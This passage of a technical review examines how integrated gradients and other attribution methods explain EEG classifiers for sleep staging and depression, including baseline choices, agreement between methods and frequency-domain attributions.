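Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem, which is that IG's scores partly follow the size of the readings, and the reference also measures the signal's size. This link can be strong even without a network. If a recording consisted only of delta waves with Gaussian values, its absolute readings would have a rank correlation of 0.65 with the strength of the rhythm, more than twice IG's best result in the table. IG would not automatically benefit from this, because its scores can be positive or negative.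 But if large readings mostly raise the class score, some of IG's lead over saliency will come from the multiplication. Sandhu and colleagues suggest testing this with trivial maps and randomized networks.

For deep sleep, the correlation also depended little on how well the network recognised the stage. On Sleep-EDF, the network's F1 score for deep sleep was 87 out of 100, and IG's correlation was 0.290. In the DREAMT group with the fewest breathing interruptions, the F1 score was only 33, but the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.314. The maps also leave out the last part of the system, which revises each segment's stage using the neighbouring segments, so they do not fully explain the stage that a doctor would see.

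### Depression and two baselines

Šarčević and Frid checked whether different methods agree. They trained InceptionTime on two-second EEG segments from 70 people with depression and 70 without, and it classified 91% of the people correctly. According to the methods section, they ran IG with a baseline of zeros and with Gaussian noise that had the mean and variance of the training data, but the results section refers to zeros and baselines specific to each person. The earlier finding that two baselines gave similar channel rankings comes from this study. Because of the inconsistency, that finding is weak evidence that a noise baseline would make no difference.

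The rankings also hide most differences between individual maps, because the researchers averaged the absolute scores for each of the 19 electrodes over time, segments and people. When they looked at scores over time, the patterns were unstable and hard to interpret.

The researchers used Kendall's τ to compare how the methods ranked the electrodes. IG and Grad-CAM had a τ of 0.93, so they ordered only about 6 of the 171 electrode pairs differently. Grad-CAM scores the features in a late layer of the network, and the researchers note that it does not give precise scores for electrodes, so they supplemented it with input × gradient. The 0.93 may therefore largely reflect the similarity of IG and input × gradient. IG also agreed closely (τ = 0.89) with a method that shuffles whole channels between recordings.

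DeepSHAP agreed much less with the other methods, with values of 0.36 to 0.44. Šarčević and Frid attribute this to its Shapley formulation, but DeepSHAP also used 40 real training segments as baselines, which could be another cause. None of these figures measures faithfulness, since two maps can agree without being right, for example because both multiply a gradient by the same recording.

### Scoring frequencies instead of samples

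Since the information in EEG often lies in rhythms, a user may prefer one score per frequency to one score per sample. The Fourier transform splits a signal into waves that add up to it. The general method in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology* (2020) puts the inverse transform in front of the model, so that the combined model takes frequencies as input and returns the same output as before. Any attribution method can then score the frequencies. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) adds the transform to the network as extra layers and derives the corresponding rule for LRP.

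For input × gradient, the chain rule gives a simple result. If $u_{k,t}$ is the value at time $t$ of the wave with frequency $k$, the score of that frequency is

$$\phi_k = \sum_t u_{k,t}\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_t}$$

The waves add up to the signal, so adding these scores over all frequencies gives $\sum_t x_t\,\partial f/\partial x_t$, the total of the ordinary map. The same holds for any invertible linear transform. For IG, the average gradient along the path replaces the gradient, and the waves come from the difference between the input and the baseline. A linear transform keeps a straight line straight, so the network receives the same signals along the path, and the scores still add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

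A model that adds the first and third samples of the signal (3, 1, 3, 1) outputs 6, and its ordinary input × gradient map is (3, 0, 3, 0). The signal is also the sum of a constant level of 2 and an alternating wave (1, −1, 1, −1), which receive scores of 4 and 2. Both sets of scores add up to the output. The wave receives a score even though the model only adds two samples and does not detect a rhythm, so a score for a frequency is not evidence that the network detects that frequency.

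If the model's gradients stay the same, a constant offset from an amplifier changes only the zero-frequency component's input × gradient score in the frequency domain. The offset therefore cannot distort the scores of the rhythms, although it can distort every score in the time domain. Saliency has no total to preserve, and its frequency scores depend on how the software scales the Fourier coefficients, much as its channel scores depend on the sensor's units.

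Non-linear transforms affect the two methods differently. Suppose a model returns its input, 10, and the user attributes the output to the logarithm of the input instead of the input itself. Input × gradient changes from 10 to 23. IG with a baseline of 1 gives 9 in both cases, because it adds up the change in output along the path, whatever the path's shape.

### Cross-domain integrated gradients

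Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend IG to transforms with complex values. A Fourier coefficient is a complex number that holds both the size of a wave and its timing. Their formula combines the two into one real score:

$$\text{IG}_k = 2\int_0^1 \text{Re}\left[(z_k - z'_k)\,\frac{\partial (f \circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_k}\right] d\alpha$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the transforms of the input and baseline, $T^{-1}$ is the inverse transform, and Re takes the real part. They prove that the scores are complete.

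The method was tested on a hand-built network, so its workings were known. One filter passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz, the other passes those above, and the network averages the positive part of each filter's output. For waves near 1 Hz and 4 Hz, ordinary IG highlighted points at regular intervals, which did not explain the decision. The frequency map correctly attributed the score to the 1 Hz or the 4 Hz component. Because the network has no biases, input × gradient would give the same frequency map as IG with a zero baseline. The improvement in this example therefore comes from the transform to the frequency domain, not from integrating gradients along a path.

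Kechris and colleagues also applied the method to heart-rate estimation from wearable sensors, seizure detection from EEG, and forecasting. For seizures they used independent component analysis, which separates the channels into statistically independent sources. This suits EEG because each source reaches many electrodes, and scoring the source avoids dividing the credit among them. They say that time-domain maps cannot provide these insights, which is true of the finished maps. But if the transform is linear, the new scores can be calculated from the average gradient that IG computes in the time domain, without another integration.

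Taking the Fourier transform of the finished map gives a different result. For the oscillation detector from the section on synthetic series, the IG scores are proportional to the square of the wave. Squaring a wave doubles its frequency, so the transformed map peaks at zero and at twice the detector's frequency. *Right on Time* (2024) also transforms the map, but computes it by multiplying the average gradient by the absolute distance from the baseline. In this example, that moves the main peak back to the detector's frequency, but the scores no longer satisfy completeness.

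Frequency scores also don't show how rhythms interact. Wang and colleagues point out that EEG rhythms are coupled, so changing one band at a time can miss their joint effect. If a network's output is the product of two rhythms' strengths, 2 and 3, removing either rhythm lowers the output from 6 to 0. Input × gradient gives each rhythm a score of 6, for a total of 12, while IG with a zero baseline gives each 3. Neither map shows that the network needs both. Wang and colleagues instead learn a mask over all frequencies at once, which hides as much of the spectrum as possible while keeping the prediction. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) notes that an earlier mask method, FLEXtime, assumes the rhythms stay the same throughout the recording. That assumption fails for sleep spindles, short 12–15 Hz bursts that help identify stage N2.
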